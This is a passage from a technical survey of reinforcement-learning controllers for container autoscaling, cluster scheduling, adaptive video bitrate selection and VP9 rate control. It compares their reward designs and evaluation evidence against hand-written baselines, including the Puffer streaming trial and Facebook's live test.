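| Decima, average completion time | +3.0% | +716,396 | +8,044 | +2,001 |

Seven of the nine predictions were wrong. The two correct ones concerned Rossi's autoscaler, which performed worse than the threshold rule on all 30 windows before any disturbance.

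Khilji and colleagues argue that learning's apparent success here mostly reflects weak baselines, and Rossi's 965-unit win under lag is their clearest example. The threshold rule in the simulator had none of Kubernetes's stabilizing features. Because it acted on old data, it kept adding containers after there were enough and removing them after there were too few. The number of containers swung between the minimum of one and the maximum of ten, and load repeatedly reached about three times capacity.

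The researchers then built a controller that follows the Kubernetes specification, with the 10% tolerance and the 300-second wait, and repeated the comparison.

| Condition | Rossi against the threshold rule | Rossi against the Kubernetes equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −85.8 | −31.6 |
| Lag | +965.1 | +23.0 |
| Heavier tail | −106.0 | −52.4 |
| Misleading input | −91.0 | −36.8 |

Rossi's advantage under lag shrank by a factor of about 42, and the Kubernetes equivalent did better in the other three comparisons. These results did not depend much on how the researchers configured the Kubernetes equivalent. Across eight combinations of target utilisation and waiting time, Rossi's lead under lag never exceeded 62 units, and it disappeared at targets of 60% or more.

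The table also shows that, without any disturbance, the plain threshold rule cost about 54 units less than the steadier Kubernetes equivalent, which held on to containers it no longer needed. An engineer who tested only in those conditions would have picked the threshold rule, which collapses under lag.

Rossi and colleagues had not compared their policy with either rule. According to Khilji and colleagues, Rossi's group published comparisons with fixed deployments and other learned versions, although the simulator included the threshold rule. The re-test matched the published figures to within 0.4%, so the results were accurate and the problem was the choice of baselines. Rossi's autoscaler keeps learning while it runs, and this affects its performance. When the researchers froze its table, it lost to the threshold rule under lag by 233.7 units.

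### DeepRM and Decima against other opponents

DeepRM's large win under lag is also weak evidence of DeepRM's own merits. In the test, a delayed decision could become impossible by the time it took effect, and the scheduler then did nothing. Tetris* lost its decision this way in 68.6% of the disturbed steps. When the researchers let Tetris* start the first job that fitted instead, the gap between the two schedulers fell by 63%, though DeepRM still won.

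Decima is harder to judge because its released code contains only the simulator and two simple schedulers for comparison, which cannot be used to check the 21% improvement measured on real machines. The retrained policy beat the stronger of the two schedulers, which divides the cluster into fixed shares, by 3.0%. This does not show that the 21% was wrong, since the two figures come from different baselines and environments.

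Decima also beat a scheduler written by Khilji and colleagues, which runs the job with the least remaining work, in all four conditions. They count this in Decima's favour, but it is fairly weak evidence because the new scheduler appears to be weaker than the fixed-share one, although they call it stronger. With misleading input, Decima beat the fixed-share scheduler by about 2,000 units and the new one by about 150,000. The new scheduler also trailed by more in the other two disturbed conditions. Decima's win over the fixed-share scheduler under lag depended on the amount of lag. At a quarter of the main setting, the fixed-share scheduler did better on 24 of 30 seeds.

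The re-test covers only three systems, two of them from the same research group, and ran entirely in simulators. Khilji and colleagues acknowledge that the simulators leave out much of what determines performance in production, but argue that comparing the two controllers is still valid because both face the same conditions. That holds only for performance inside the simulator. If each reconfiguration disrupts a real service in ways the simulator ignores, the comparison favours whichever controller reconfigures more.

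### Reconfiguration churn

In the undisturbed runs, Rossi's policy made about 1,500 reconfigurations per window, while the threshold rule made 56. Most operators would consider this difference important, but at a weight of 0.01 the extra reconfigurations add only about 14 cost units. A reader who saw only the total cost would not know that Rossi's policy changed the service about 27 times as often.

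When Khilji and colleagues recalculated the costs with a reconfiguration weight of 0.30, the threshold rule's lead grew from 99 to 487 units. Their tables give the undisturbed lead as 85.8 rather than 99, and they do not explain the difference. The 85.8 comes from the 30-window test and is the appropriate figure for the comparison itself. The 99 is useful only as the baseline for the 487.

Changing the weight on churn did not change the winner in any of the conditions. In the undisturbed case, the learned policy was 99 units behind, and only 14 of those came from churn. It was therefore also about 85 units behind on response time and resources combined, and a higher weight on churn could only widen the gap. In a closer contest, the weight could decide the winner. If the learned policy had been 10 units ahead overall, it would have won at a weight of 0.01 and lost heavily at 0.30 with the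 same behaviour.

The reward included the right quantity but weighted it wrongly, which gave the policy a reason to behave as it did. At a weight of 0.30, removing a container and putting it back would subtract 0.60 from the reward, and the container would have to stay away for 67 steps, instead of three, to make up for it. Kubernetes limits churn without a penalty, by waiting 300 seconds before it removes anything. An engineer could impose the same wait on a learned policy.

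### Should an SLO be a term in the sum?

Khilji and colleagues object to putting an SLO in a weighted sum at any weight, because it is a condition the system has to maintain. They propose deriving objectives from the operator's contracts and treating them as hard constraints, as in the constrained problem from the first section, or as a preferred distribution of outcomes.

Rossi's cost function has the same weakness as the fixed multiplier in the first section. It gives the SLO 90% of the weight but doesn't require the policy to meet the target 99% of the time, so the number of violations depends on the traffic. On a service with erratic demand, a policy that minimizes the cost function might still fall short of 99% every day.

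In *A Deep Q-learning Scaling Policy for Elastic Application Deployment* (2021), Rossi makes a reasonable case for using a weighted sum as the reward. Rossi argues that weights let users express what they want, while thresholds force them to specify how to get it. Users usually care about response time, but a threshold rule makes them choose a processor utilisation and hope that it produces the right one. Rossi trained a neural-network scaling policy with three sets of weights on a simulated service, with a target response time of 15 milliseconds and at most ten containers.

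| Weight on response time | Weight on resources | Time over the target | Average containers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.05% | 6.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 39.23% | 3.58 |
| 0 | 1 | 88.51% | 1.58 |

The weights do influence the policy, as Rossi says, but few people who asked for an equal balance would expect the service to miss its target 39% of the time. The weights are not the only cause. If a violation counts as 1, resource use counts as the fraction of ten containers in use, and the two are weighted equally, the policy trained with equal weights scores 0.375 per step. The policy trained on response time alone scores 0.337, and lower is better. Training with equal weights therefore failed to find the best policy for those weights, perhaps because the figures include the period when the policy was still learning. An operator who disliked the 39% could not tell from the result whether to change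 the weights or train for longer.

A sum also helps when the limit is impossible to meet. If a surge requires 15 containers and the service is limited to 10, every action breaks the SLO. A constraint alone then doesn't distinguish between the actions, but a penalty that grows with the delay still gives the least bad one the highest reward. Rossi's penalty would not help here if it is the same for slight and severe delays. Many SLOs also allow some failures, such as 1% of requests, so the constraint should apply to the failure rate over a period, not to every step.

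The two approaches can be combined. Two of the three terms in Rossi's cost belong in a sum, because servers have a price and an operator can at least estimate the damage from a reconfiguration. The third, a promise to customers, should be a limit unless the contract sets a price for breaking it. *Reclaimer* (2023) treats quality as a limit, aiming to use as few processor cores as possible while meeting the service's quality requirements. On two benchmark applications, it used 38 to 74% fewer cores than the industry-standard autoscaler.

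Whatever form the reward takes, Khilji and colleagues want researchers to report violations, churn, overload peaks and the slowest response times separately. Readers could then apply their own priorities. Separate reporting would have revealed the 1,500 reconfigurations in 2019.

### FIRM: more measurements and more controls

Large websites often consist of dozens of small programs, called microservices, that call one another to answer a single request. A delay in one can slow the whole request, and a shortage of processor time is only one possible cause. The controller in *FIRM* (Qiu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) uses a classifier to identify the microservice responsible for a delay. A learned policy then adjusts that microservice's processor time, memory bandwidth, cache space, disk bandwidth and network bandwidth.

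FIRM's reward is again a weighted sum. Divided by the number of resources, it is

reward = w × (target latency ÷ actual latency) + (1 − w) × average utilisation

where utilisation is the fraction of each allotment in use. Suppose that w = 0.5. A service that exactly meets its target at 50% utilisation scores 0.75. If the policy cuts the allotment so that utilisation rises to 70% and latency goes 11% over the target, the score is 0.80. The policy gains by breaking the SLO.

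The ratio also has no upper limit in the published definition. A service that responds in half the permitted time scores 2 on the first term, so the agent can receive a higher reward for making a service faster than required. This should matter little in practice, because the ratio applies only to a microservice that the classifier has identified as the cause of a problem.

Qiu and colleagues tested FIRM on 15 physical servers running four benchmark applications. It had up to 16 times fewer SLO violations than Kubernetes autoscaling and up to 9 times fewer than a rule that raises allotments gradually and cuts them sharply. It also requested 29 to 62% less processor capacity. FIRM's reward trades these two goals against each other, and FIRM improved on both in these tests.

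These measurements come from real machines, so they are stronger evidence than anything in the re-test. But the traffic was synthetic, and the researchers caused a shortage of some resource about every three seconds. Kubernetes autoscaling monitors CPU use, and they show that this barely changes when the shortage is of memory bandwidth. FIRM could measure these shortages directly and had the controls to fix them. The experiment does not include a hand-written rule with the same measurements and controls, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from learning. A similar doubt applies to the learned autoscaler for graphics processors in *VERA* (2026), which cut the slowest response times by a factor of up to 6.7 compared with baselines that monitored only the CPU.

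To limit bad decisions, FIRM sets a minimum and a maximum for each resource and uses a separate module to check every action. If the policy requests more than a server has, the module starts another container elsewhere. Starting a container from cold took about two seconds on average. Qiu and colleagues warn that changing an allotment takes up to 46 milliseconds, so FIRM responds too late to shorter spikes and can set off oscillations. If a service is slow because of a software bug, FIRM may keep giving it resources that do not help.

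### AWARE: keeping the old rule in charge during training

In *AWARE* (2023), Qiu, Mao and colleagues measured how badly a learned autoscaler performs early in training. They ran FIRM's learner on 16 types of workload in a small public-cloud cluster. Over the first 100 training episodes, it caused roughly 280 SLO violations, compared with about 5 for the standard Kubernetes autoscalers. It needed around 400 episodes to outperform them. When they moved a trained policy to a different application, its reward fell by 46% on average, and it took about 230 more episodes to recover.

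AWARE keeps the Kubernetes autoscalers in control at first, while the learner trains on records of their decisions. The learned policy takes over once the average reward reaches a level the researchers chose to match that of the Kubernetes autoscalers. AWARE then restarts training if the reward drops or becomes erratic. For critical services, the operator can return control to Kubernetes during retraining. AWARE had 16.9 times fewer SLO violations during training than the same learner without this protection. A second network summarises the characteristics of each workload, which let the policy adapt to new applications 5.5 times faster than with FIRM's method.

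The reward is nearly the same as FIRM's, except that the latency term cannot exceed 1, so beating the target earns nothing extra. Missing the target slightly still raises the reward if utilisation rises enough. AWARE's safeguards have the same weakness because they monitor the reward and not the SLO. In the example above, the policy that runs 11% over its latency target has the higher reward, so AWARE could switch to it from a rule that meets the target, and the safeguards would not detect the violation. A separate check on SLO violations would fix this without changing the learning.

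### Evidence from production

AWARE's main experiments used 1,000 synthetic applications on an 11-server cluster, although its full title refers to "Production Cloud Systems" and *VERA* lists it as having explored reinforcement learning in production cloud platforms. Qiu and colleagues assembled the applications from common types of cloud workload and drove them with traffic recorded at Microsoft Azure, so the demand was realistic but no customers depended on the result.

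Khilji and colleagues reached their negative conclusion about production use three years later, in June 2026. In the same month, *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines* (2026), from researchers at the software company Workday and George Washington University, concluded that poorly tuned baselines, reward design and unrealistic evaluation hold the field back, rather than the choice of learning algorithm.

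The closest exception is Autopilot, which Google uses to set the number and size of containers for its own jobs. Khilji and colleagues call it a hand-designed method with some machine learning added. In *AWARE*, Qiu and colleagues describe its learning component as a multi-armed bandit, the simplest form of reinforcement learning. It chooses from several hand-written formulas the one that would have worked best on a job's past usage. By both accounts, engineers wrote the formulas that set the allocation, and learning only helps to choose among them.

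## Choosing video quality over a changing connection

Researchers have tested learned policies for video streaming on real viewers, in one case over more than 30 million viewing sessions, whereas they have mostly tested learned autoscalers on synthetic traffic.

A streaming service splits each video into chunks, typically two to six seconds long, and stores each chunk at several bitrates (the number of bits used per second of video). The viewer's player downloads the chunks in order into a buffer. Playback drains the buffer by one second of video per second, and each completed download adds a whole chunk. If the buffer empties, the video stalls. Before each download, an adaptive bitrate algorithm chooses the chunk's bitrate. A higher bitrate usually looks better but takes longer to download, which leaves less video in the buffer if the connection slows down.

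The simplest hand-written algorithms choose a bitrate from the buffer level alone, fetching low bitrates when the buffer is nearly empty and higher ones as it fills. The more elaborate model predictive control (MPC) predicts the connection's throughput from the last five downloads and works out which bitrates for the next five chunks would give the best result. It fetches the first chunk at the chosen bitrate, then plans again. A variant, RobustMPC, lowers its throughput prediction when recent predictions have been wrong.

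### Pensieve's reward

Hongzi Mao, who led the work on DeepRM and Decima, also led the best-known attempt to learn this choice. *Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) describes a neural network that picks the bitrate of the next chunk. Its inputs are the throughput and download time of the last eight chunks, the next chunk's file size at each available bitrate, the seconds of video in the buffer, the number of chunks left and the previous chunk's bitrate.

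The reward is a quality of experience (QoE) score, which the researchers took from earlier work on MPC:

QoE = Σ q(Rₙ) − μ Σ Tₙ − Σ |q(Rₙ₊₁) − q(Rₙ)|

Rₙ is the bitrate of chunk n, q converts a bitrate into its value to the viewer, Tₙ is the number of seconds of stalling the chunk causes, and μ is the penalty per second of stalling. The last sum penalises changes in quality between neighbouring chunks. Because viewers' preferences differ, Mao and colleagues tried three versions of the formula and trained a separate policy for each.

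| Version | Value of a chunk, q(R) | Penalty per second of stalling, μ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | R in Mbps | 4.3 |
| Logarithmic | log(R ÷ lowest bitrate) | 2.66 |
| High definition (HD) | 1, 2, 3, 12, 15 or 20 for the six bitrates from 0.3 to 4.3 Mbps | 8 |

In the first two versions, μ equals the value of a chunk at the top bitrate, so one second of stalling cancels out the value of one four-second chunk at that bitrate. In the HD version, a second of stalling cancels out less than half the value of such a chunk.

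Suppose a connection carries 5.7 Mbps while the first two four-second chunks download and 1.2 Mbps during the next two. The buffer holds 4 seconds of video at the start. An aggressive player fetches three chunks encoded at 2.85 Mbps before it reacts to the drop.

| Chunk | Capacity (Mbps) | Bitrate (Mbps) | Buffer before (s) | Download time (s) | Stall (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 2.85 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
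| 2 | 5.7 | 2.85 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.85 | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The four bitrates add up to 9.75. The linear version subtracts 6.45 for the stall (4.3 × 1.5) and 1.65 for the drop from 2.85 to 1.2 Mbps, which leaves 1.65. A player that switches to 1.2 Mbps one chunk earlier never stalls. Its bitrates add up to 8.1, and subtracting 1.65 for the same drop leaves a score of 6.45.

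| Version | Eager player | Cautious player |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.65 | 6.45 |
| Logarithmic | 3.29 | 6.41 |
| HD | 24 | 24 |

The HD version produces a tie because raising one chunk from 1.2 to 2.85 Mbps adds 12 points, which equals the penalty for 1.5 seconds of stalling. If the stall lasted 1.4 seconds, a policy trained on this version would score higher by accepting the stall to get the higher bitrate. Some viewers might agree with that choice, but an operator can't tell from the formula how many would.

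### Training and claimed gains

Mao and colleagues trained Pensieve in a simulator that replays recordings of real connections, called traces. For each chunk, the simulator divides the file size by the recorded throughput to get the download time, drains the buffer by that amount, records any stall and adds the new chunk. It simulates 100 hours of video in 10 minutes, and training took about four hours. The traces came from a broadband survey by the US communications regulator, the FCC, and from phones on buses and trains in Norway. The researchers kept only traces with average throughput below 6 Mbps, because on faster connections the highest bitrate is often the right choice.

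The simulator assumes that a download always uses all of the recorded throughput. The researchers tested this on a 6 Mbps link and found that whether this holds depends on a setting that makes the server start slowly again after every pause. With the setting on, small chunks never reach full speed, so the throughput depends on which bitrate the algorithm picks. The researchers therefore turned it off.

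On the broadband traces, Pensieve's average QoE exceeded that of RobustMPC, the strongest competitor, by 15.5% with the linear formula, 18.9% with the logarithmic one and 24.6% with the HD one. Much of the gain came from fewer stalls. A policy trained only on artificial traces still beat RobustMPC, which suggested that Pensieve would work on connections that were not in its training data.

Percentage differences in QoE scores are hard to interpret, however. In the example above, the cautious player scores almost four times as much as the eager one on the linear formula but the same on the HD formula. The tests on real networks, in which Pensieve again performed best, were also short. The researchers played one 193-second video ten times with each method on a mobile network, a coffee shop's Wi-Fi and a link between Shanghai and Boston, which is about half an hour of video per method on each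 network.

### The Puffer trial

A group at Stanford University then ran a much larger test. They built Puffer, a free website that streams six American television channels live, and randomly assigned each visit to one of five bitrate algorithms without telling the viewer which. The five were a buffer-based rule, MPC, RobustMPC, Pensieve and the group's own algorithm, Fugu.

The group asked Pensieve's designers for advice, trained six models with different exploration settings and chose the one that did best on a few real networks. But they could not change Pensieve's reward from bitrate to picture quality. The other four algorithms used SSIM, which measures how closely a compressed picture matches the original. The group also used SSIM to score the trial, reporting it in decibels, where higher is better.

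The group released a preprint, *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2019), whose primary analysis covers 458,801 streams and 8.5 years of video. The published version (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) covers 637,189 streams and 13.1 years. Between the two versions, a new member of the team found and corrected bugs in the analysis software.

| Algorithm | Time stalled, 2019 | Picture quality, 2019 | Time stalled, 2020 | Picture quality, 2020 |
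|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.12% | 16.9 dB | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | 0.25% | 16.8 dB | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer-based rule | 0.19% | 16.8 dB | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.5 dB | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.10% | 16.2 dB | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Every quality score fell by about 0.2 dB, but Pensieve stayed 0.3 dB behind the buffer-based rule, and the stall figures for these two did not change. Pensieve stalled for about 6.1 seconds per hour, slightly less than the rule's 6.8. In the preprint, Yan and colleagues call the two statistically indistinguishable on stalls and conclude that the simple rule delivers a better picture.

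Pensieve looked better on connections slower than 6 Mbps. These account for only 14% of viewing time but 83% of stalls in the published data, and they are also the kind Pensieve was trained on. According to the preprint, Pensieve reduced stalling on these connections but considerably lowered picture quality. An operator whose viewers mostly have poor connections might accept that tradeoff.

### Why small gains are hard to detect

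Only 4% of the streams in the published analysis had any stalls, and viewing time varies enormously, so a few long streams on bad connections can move an algorithm's average. Yan and colleagues calculate that even with a full year of video for each algorithm, a 20% reduction in stalling time would be too small to distinguish from chance at the usual 95% confidence level. With two and a half years per algorithm, the margin of error on stalling time was still between 13% and 21% of its value. Earlier papers, including the one on Pensieve, had claimed gains of 3% to 25% based on replayed traces or live tests lasting hours or days.

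*Continual learning improves Internet video streaming*, an early abstract from the same group, reports that Fugu stalled 5 to 13 times less than the other four algorithms over nine days of Puffer data from January 2019. The data covered 8,131 hours of video, or roughly ten weeks per algorithm if the split was even. In the published trial, no algorithm stalled more than 1.7 times as much as Fugu, and RobustMPC stalled slightly less. The software may have changed between the two, but a difference that large is a reason to be wary of short live tests.

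Noise also limits how a policy can learn, because training depends on detecting small differences in reward. Yan and colleagues estimate that reliably distinguishing two algorithms whose true performance differs by 15% takes about two years of video, and training requires many such comparisons. A simulator can remove most of the chance variation by replaying the same trace for both algorithms, as with the input-dependent baselines used in job scheduling, but the policy then depends on how accurate the simulator is.

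### Fugu: learning to predict, not to decide

Fugu's neural network only predicts how long a chunk of a given size will take to arrive. It receives the sizes and download times of the last eight chunks, the size of the chunk being considered, and several measurements that the server's networking software already collects, such as the number of packets still in transit. It outputs a probability for each of 21 ranges of download time, from under a quarter of a second to more than 9.75 seconds.

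A conventional MPC planner then chooses the bitrates. For each candidate, it calculates

picture quality − λ × change in picture quality − μ × expected stalling time

with λ = 1 and μ = 100, and picks the plan with the highest total over the next five chunks. A second of stalling therefore costs as much as losing 1 dB on 100 chunks, or more than three minutes of video.

This division makes learning much easier. The network trains by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the correct answer. Each chunk that Puffer sends provides an example within seconds, whichever algorithm chose it, because the correct answer is the time the chunk took. Training doesn't require waiting for a rare stall or working out which of many earlier decisions caused it. It also doesn't require a simulator, because real viewers generate the data.

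In the published trial, Fugu had the highest picture quality, the least variation in quality and fewer stalls than every algorithm except RobustMPC, whose picture was much worse. Replacing Fugu's probabilities with a single best guess increased stalling fivefold, although that test covered only 39 days' worth of video. Stalling was 2.5 times higher when a linear formula replaced the neural network. Retraining every day brought no measurable benefit over using a version several months old.

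MPC and RobustMPC use the same objective as Fugu, with the same weights, but MPC stalled for 0.22% of the time and RobustMPC's picture quality was 0.6 dB lower than Fugu's. The three differ in how they forecast the connection, and a good objective did not make up for the poor forecasts of MPC and RobustMPC.

### Unrepresentative traces or the wrong reward?

Pensieve's disappointing result on Puffer has two main explanations. One is that its training traces did not resemble Puffer's connections. The other is that it maximised bitrate while the trial measured picture quality.

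The FCC traces have a markedly different spread of speeds from Puffer's connections. The Stanford group also trained a version of Fugu in an emulator, where real software runs over an artificial network that follows the FCC traces. This version performed far worse on Puffer than every other algorithm, even though its objective counted picture quality. A learned algorithm with a sound objective can therefore still perform badly if its training conditions are poor.

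To test the explanation on Pensieve itself, Yan and colleagues retrained it on traces from real Puffer sessions and ran a new comparison in January 2020, with 244,028 streams. The retrained version improved on the original but was still significantly worse than the buffer-based rule and Fugu. This is evidence against unrepresentative traces being the whole explanation. But even a trace from a real session leaves out how throughput depends on the size of the chunk or on other traffic, and the experiment does little to show whether the simulator that replays the traces was adequate.

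One argument against the reward is that the same bitrate gives different picture quality from one chunk to the next. When compressed, a chunk showing a newsreader at a desk needs fewer bits than one showing a football match to look equally good. On Puffer, Pensieve came second in average bitrate but fourth in picture quality, and Fugu and the two MPC algorithms delivered a better picture for each byte sent. *Comyco* (2019), a learned algorithm designed around picture quality, reports 7.37% better average quality than Pensieve for the same stalling time. But it also learns by imitation, so the reward is not the only difference between the two.

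But the reward can't be the whole explanation either. The buffer-based rule had the highest bitrate on Puffer, above Pensieve's, even though Pensieve's reward uses bitrate as its proxy for quality. Pensieve stalled slightly less, but under the linear formula's penalty of 4.3, the difference of 0.02 percentage points is equivalent to less than 2 kilobits per second on an average two-second chunk. Unless the rule's lead in bitrate was that small, Pensieve could have earned a higher reward only through steadier bitrates. The paper reports changes in picture quality, which were slightly smaller for Pensieve (1.05 dB against 1.11), but not changes in bitrate, so its results don't show which algorithm would have scored higher on Pensieve's full reward.

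The experiments that the group ran leave a gap where the decisive one should be.

| Algorithm and objective | Trained on public traces | Trained on Puffer data |
|---|---|---|
| Pensieve, bitrate | Worse picture than the buffer-based rule | Improved, still worse than the rule |
| Pensieve, picture quality | Not tested | Not tested |
| Fugu, picture quality | Far worse than all others | Best overall |

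The middle row would also need one more control. Fugu, MPC, RobustMPC and the buffer-based rule received the SSIM of every available version of each chunk, while Pensieve received only bitrates. A version of Pensieve with a picture-quality reward would need SSIM as an input, and that information might help even without the new reward. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such a version might do better. They also stress that the trial covers live television from a single university server, and that Pensieve could still be useful for similar, pre-recorded videos on familiar networks.

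In fairness to Pensieve, the buffer-based rule it was compared with on Puffer was strong. That rule uses the buffer to set a limit on chunk size, then picks the version with the best picture under that limit, so it also benefited from the better quality measure.

### Facebook's search for reward weights

Mao also worked with engineers at Facebook on a live test of a similar policy, ABRL. *Real-world Video Adaptation with Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes how they chose the reward. For each chunk, it was

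reward = w₁ × bitrateᵃ − w₂ × (stalling time)ᵇ + w₃ × (1 if there was a stall, otherwise 0)

Facebook's teams had to choose the three weights and the two exponents. The last term needs a negative weight to discourage stalls. The teams wanted a policy that beat the existing algorithm on both stalls and picture quality, which they measured by bitrate. That goal is clear, but it doesn't determine a particular set of weights.

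The engineers therefore searched for the weights, using a method called constrained Bayesian optimisation:

1. They stated the aim in terms of results: the highest video quality for which stalling is at most 5% worse than under the existing algorithm.
2. They drew 64 random settings of the weights and exponents, trained a policy on each, and measured its quality and stalling on traces that it had not trained on.
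3. They fitted a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to these results. For any untried setting, it estimates the quality and stalling that training would produce, and how uncertain each estimate is.
4. They used the model to pick the next batch of settings, favouring those with a large expected improvement in quality and a good chance of staying within the stalling limit.
5. They trained policies on the new batch, added the results to the model and repeated the process.

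As a simplified example of the fourth step, suppose one setting is predicted to improve quality by 3% but has a 30% chance of meeting the limit, while another is predicted to improve it by 1.5% with a 90% chance. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.9 for the first and 1.35 for the second, so the search tries the second. The method works because a small change in the weights usually causes a small change in the results, so the results of one training run help predict those of runs with similar weights.

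Within three rounds, the search had reached settings where quality could be improved only by allowing more stalls. A few of these settings gave better quality and fewer stalls than the existing algorithm. For the live test, the engineers chose policies from the region with the largest reduction in stalls.

With this procedure, the operator doesn't have to specify how many Mbps a second of stalling is worth. The limit applies to measured results, and the weights are only used to produce a policy that meets it. In Roy and colleagues' video-game experiment, none of 343 combinations of weights worked, which shows why a guided search is attractive. But the engineers checked the limit only in a simulator, and a policy that meets it there can break it on real connections.

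### A linear rule and 30 million sessions

The policy that reached viewers was not the neural network. The engineers noticed that its choices followed a nearly linear pattern, and replaced it with

target bitrate = a × predicted bandwidth + b × seconds in buffer + c

The player picks the highest available bitrate below the target. To find a, b and c, the engineers sampled many combinations of bandwidth and buffer, averaged the network's choices for each and fitted the formula to those averages. Engineers can read and check such a rule. In simulation, the rule increased average stalling by 0.8% and the 95th percentile of stalling by 8.9%.

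A linear policy trained directly by reinforcement learning performed worse than Facebook's existing algorithm, so the neural network was useful for finding a good simple rule. Mao and colleagues concede, however, that other methods such as Bayesian optimisation are currently more practical than reinforcement learning when the rule is simple and its form is known.

In a week-long A/B test with more than 30 million sessions worldwide, the linear rule raised average bitrate by 1.6%, reduced stalls by 0.4% and increased watch time by 0.2%. On connections below 500 kilobits per second, bitrate rose by 5.9% and stalls fell by 2.4%. These gains are far smaller than Pensieve's in simulation. The engineers attribute this mainly to testing in web browsers, where Facebook viewers tend to have good connections. The baseline was also a carefully tuned production algorithm.

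The increase in bitrate is well supported, with a 99% confidence interval above zero on every day of the week. Yan and colleagues point out that the reduction in stalls is within the statistical noise, even with 30 million sessions. The safest conclusion is that the rule raised bitrate without causing more stalls. Puffer's results give a reason to doubt that viewers saw a 1.6% better picture, because the test did not measure picture quality separately from bitrate.

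### Rewards based on what viewers think or do

Bitrate remains a common basis for the reward. Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Neural Adaptive Wireless Video Streaming via Lower-Layer Information Exposure*, use the same three-part QoE score, with a value for bitrate that rises more slowly at higher bitrates. Their formula still gives a newsreader and a football match the same value at the same bitrate. They improve the policy by giving it measurements from the phone's radio connection, which respond to changes 200 to 300 milliseconds sooner than the throughput a video player measures. They then adjust the policy to each user with fresh data. On datasets they collected, the radio measurements raised QoE by 6.8 to 14.4% over earlier methods, and the adjustment to each user added 6 to 28%. These gains are in the QoE score and, as the trial on Puffer showed, such gains may shrink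 or vanish with real viewers.

An operator could instead choose the reward by asking viewers what they prefer. Yan and colleagues cite several studies that calibrated QoE formulas against people's opinions or behaviour. In the four-chunk example, researchers could show people both sequences and ask which they preferred. If most chose the sequence without a stall, the HD formula's penalty of 8 would be too low for them. With enough comparisons, a model could learn to predict viewers' preferences, and its predictions could serve as the reward.

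Such a reward would replace guessed weights with evidence, but ratings cover only the sequences people have seen, and a policy in training may find others that the model scores too highly. A single model would also average over viewers who want different things. Someone following a lecture may tolerate a blurred picture to avoid interruptions, while someone watching a nature film may not.

Streaming companies already care about watch time, and it can be measured without asking viewers what they prefer. If viewers stay longer when the video is better, watch time reflects how they weigh stalls against sharpness, so the operator doesn't have to choose weights. On Puffer, people assigned to Fugu stayed 5 to 9% longer on average than those assigned to the other algorithms (the preprint had reported 10 to 20%).

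That difference came entirely from visits lasting more than three hours, about 4% of the total. Yan and colleagues say they do not understand what caused it. Even if better video caused it, the signal would be hard to learn from. An average visit of 33.6 minutes contains about 1,000 two-second chunks, so a single number at the end would have to serve as the reward for all of those decisions.

Typical simulators can't measure how a policy affects watch time. In Facebook's simulator, each session ends when the recorded viewer stopped watching, so every policy gets the same watch time. Training on watch time would require either experiments on live viewers or a model of when people leave, and a policy could exploit any errors in that model.

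The definition of watch time also matters. Puffer's researchers measured it from the start of playback to the end, including stalls. Someone who sits through a 30-minute programme with one minute of stalling has a watch time of 31 minutes, so a policy trained to maximise this figure could gain from stalls too short to drive viewers away. An operator can subtract the stalls, but watch time also depends on things unrelated to picture quality, such as whether a match is close or whether someone left a programme running in an empty room.

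Watch time is therefore another proxy, and it reflects the company's interests more than the viewer's. It is more useful as a check on a policy trained for a different objective. Facebook's engineers used it this way, and if bitrate had risen while watch time fell, they would have had reason to re-examine the reward.

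## Keeping an encoded video within its bit budget

An encoder is a program that compresses a video to a target bitrate, producing the versions that a video player chooses from. If a version meant for 512 kilobits per second (kbps) comes out at 600 kbps, it takes longer to download than planned, and playback may stall on slow connections. An encoding that exceeds its target has therefore failed, regardless of picture quality.

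Rate control is the part of the encoder responsible for meeting the target bitrate. At 512 kbps, a five-second clip of 150 frames has a budget of 2,560 kilobits, an average of about 17 per frame. Rate control divides this budget among the frames by giving each one a quantisation parameter (QP), a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the encoder rounds the numbers describing the picture. A lower QP gives a more accurate picture but uses more bits.

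Dividing the bits equally would waste some of them, because some scenes need far fewer than others. Encoders also store most frames as differences from other frames, so extra bits in a reference frame can improve every frame that depends on it. A controller that uses many bits on a quiet opening may have too few left for a busy ending. The clip has 256¹⁵⁰ possible QP sequences, far too many to try.

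In *Neural Rate Control for Video Encoding using Imitation Learning*, Mao, Gu and colleagues (2020) tried to improve on the rate control in libvpx, an open-source encoder for the VP9 video format that YouTube uses. They searched separately for better quantization parameters (QPs) for each of 1,600 videos. The QPs they found reduced the bitrate by an average of 13% at equal quality, which is a rough estimate of the room for improvement.

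They then trained a neural network to imitate the search results. The network kept within the target on only just over half the videos, so they added a conventional feedback controller, which shifts the QP when the running total of bits leaves a set range. The combination had a median saving of 8.5% on 200 new videos. With a target of 512 kbps, it stayed below 520 kbps on 86% of them, compared with 99% for libvpx.

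### MuZero as a rate controller

The next version replaced imitation with reinforcement learning. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) describes MuZero-RC, an adaptation of MuZero, a DeepMind program that had learned to play chess, Go and Atari games.

The encoder goes through each video twice. The first pass collects statistics on every frame, such as how much motion it contains and how well the encoder can predict it from its neighbours. In the second pass, MuZero-RC sets the QP of one frame at a time. Its inputs are the first-pass statistics for the whole video; the QP, size and quality of each frame encoded so far; the type of the next frame; the target bitrate; and the fraction of the budget already spent.

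MuZero-RC has three neural networks. The first condenses these inputs into 512 numbers. The second predicts how choosing a given QP would change those numbers, so the program can look ahead without running the encoder. The third gives a probability for each of the 256 QPs and an estimate of the final reward. This third network also predicts the video's quality and bitrate, which Mandhane and colleagues found crucial for learning how the encoder behaves.

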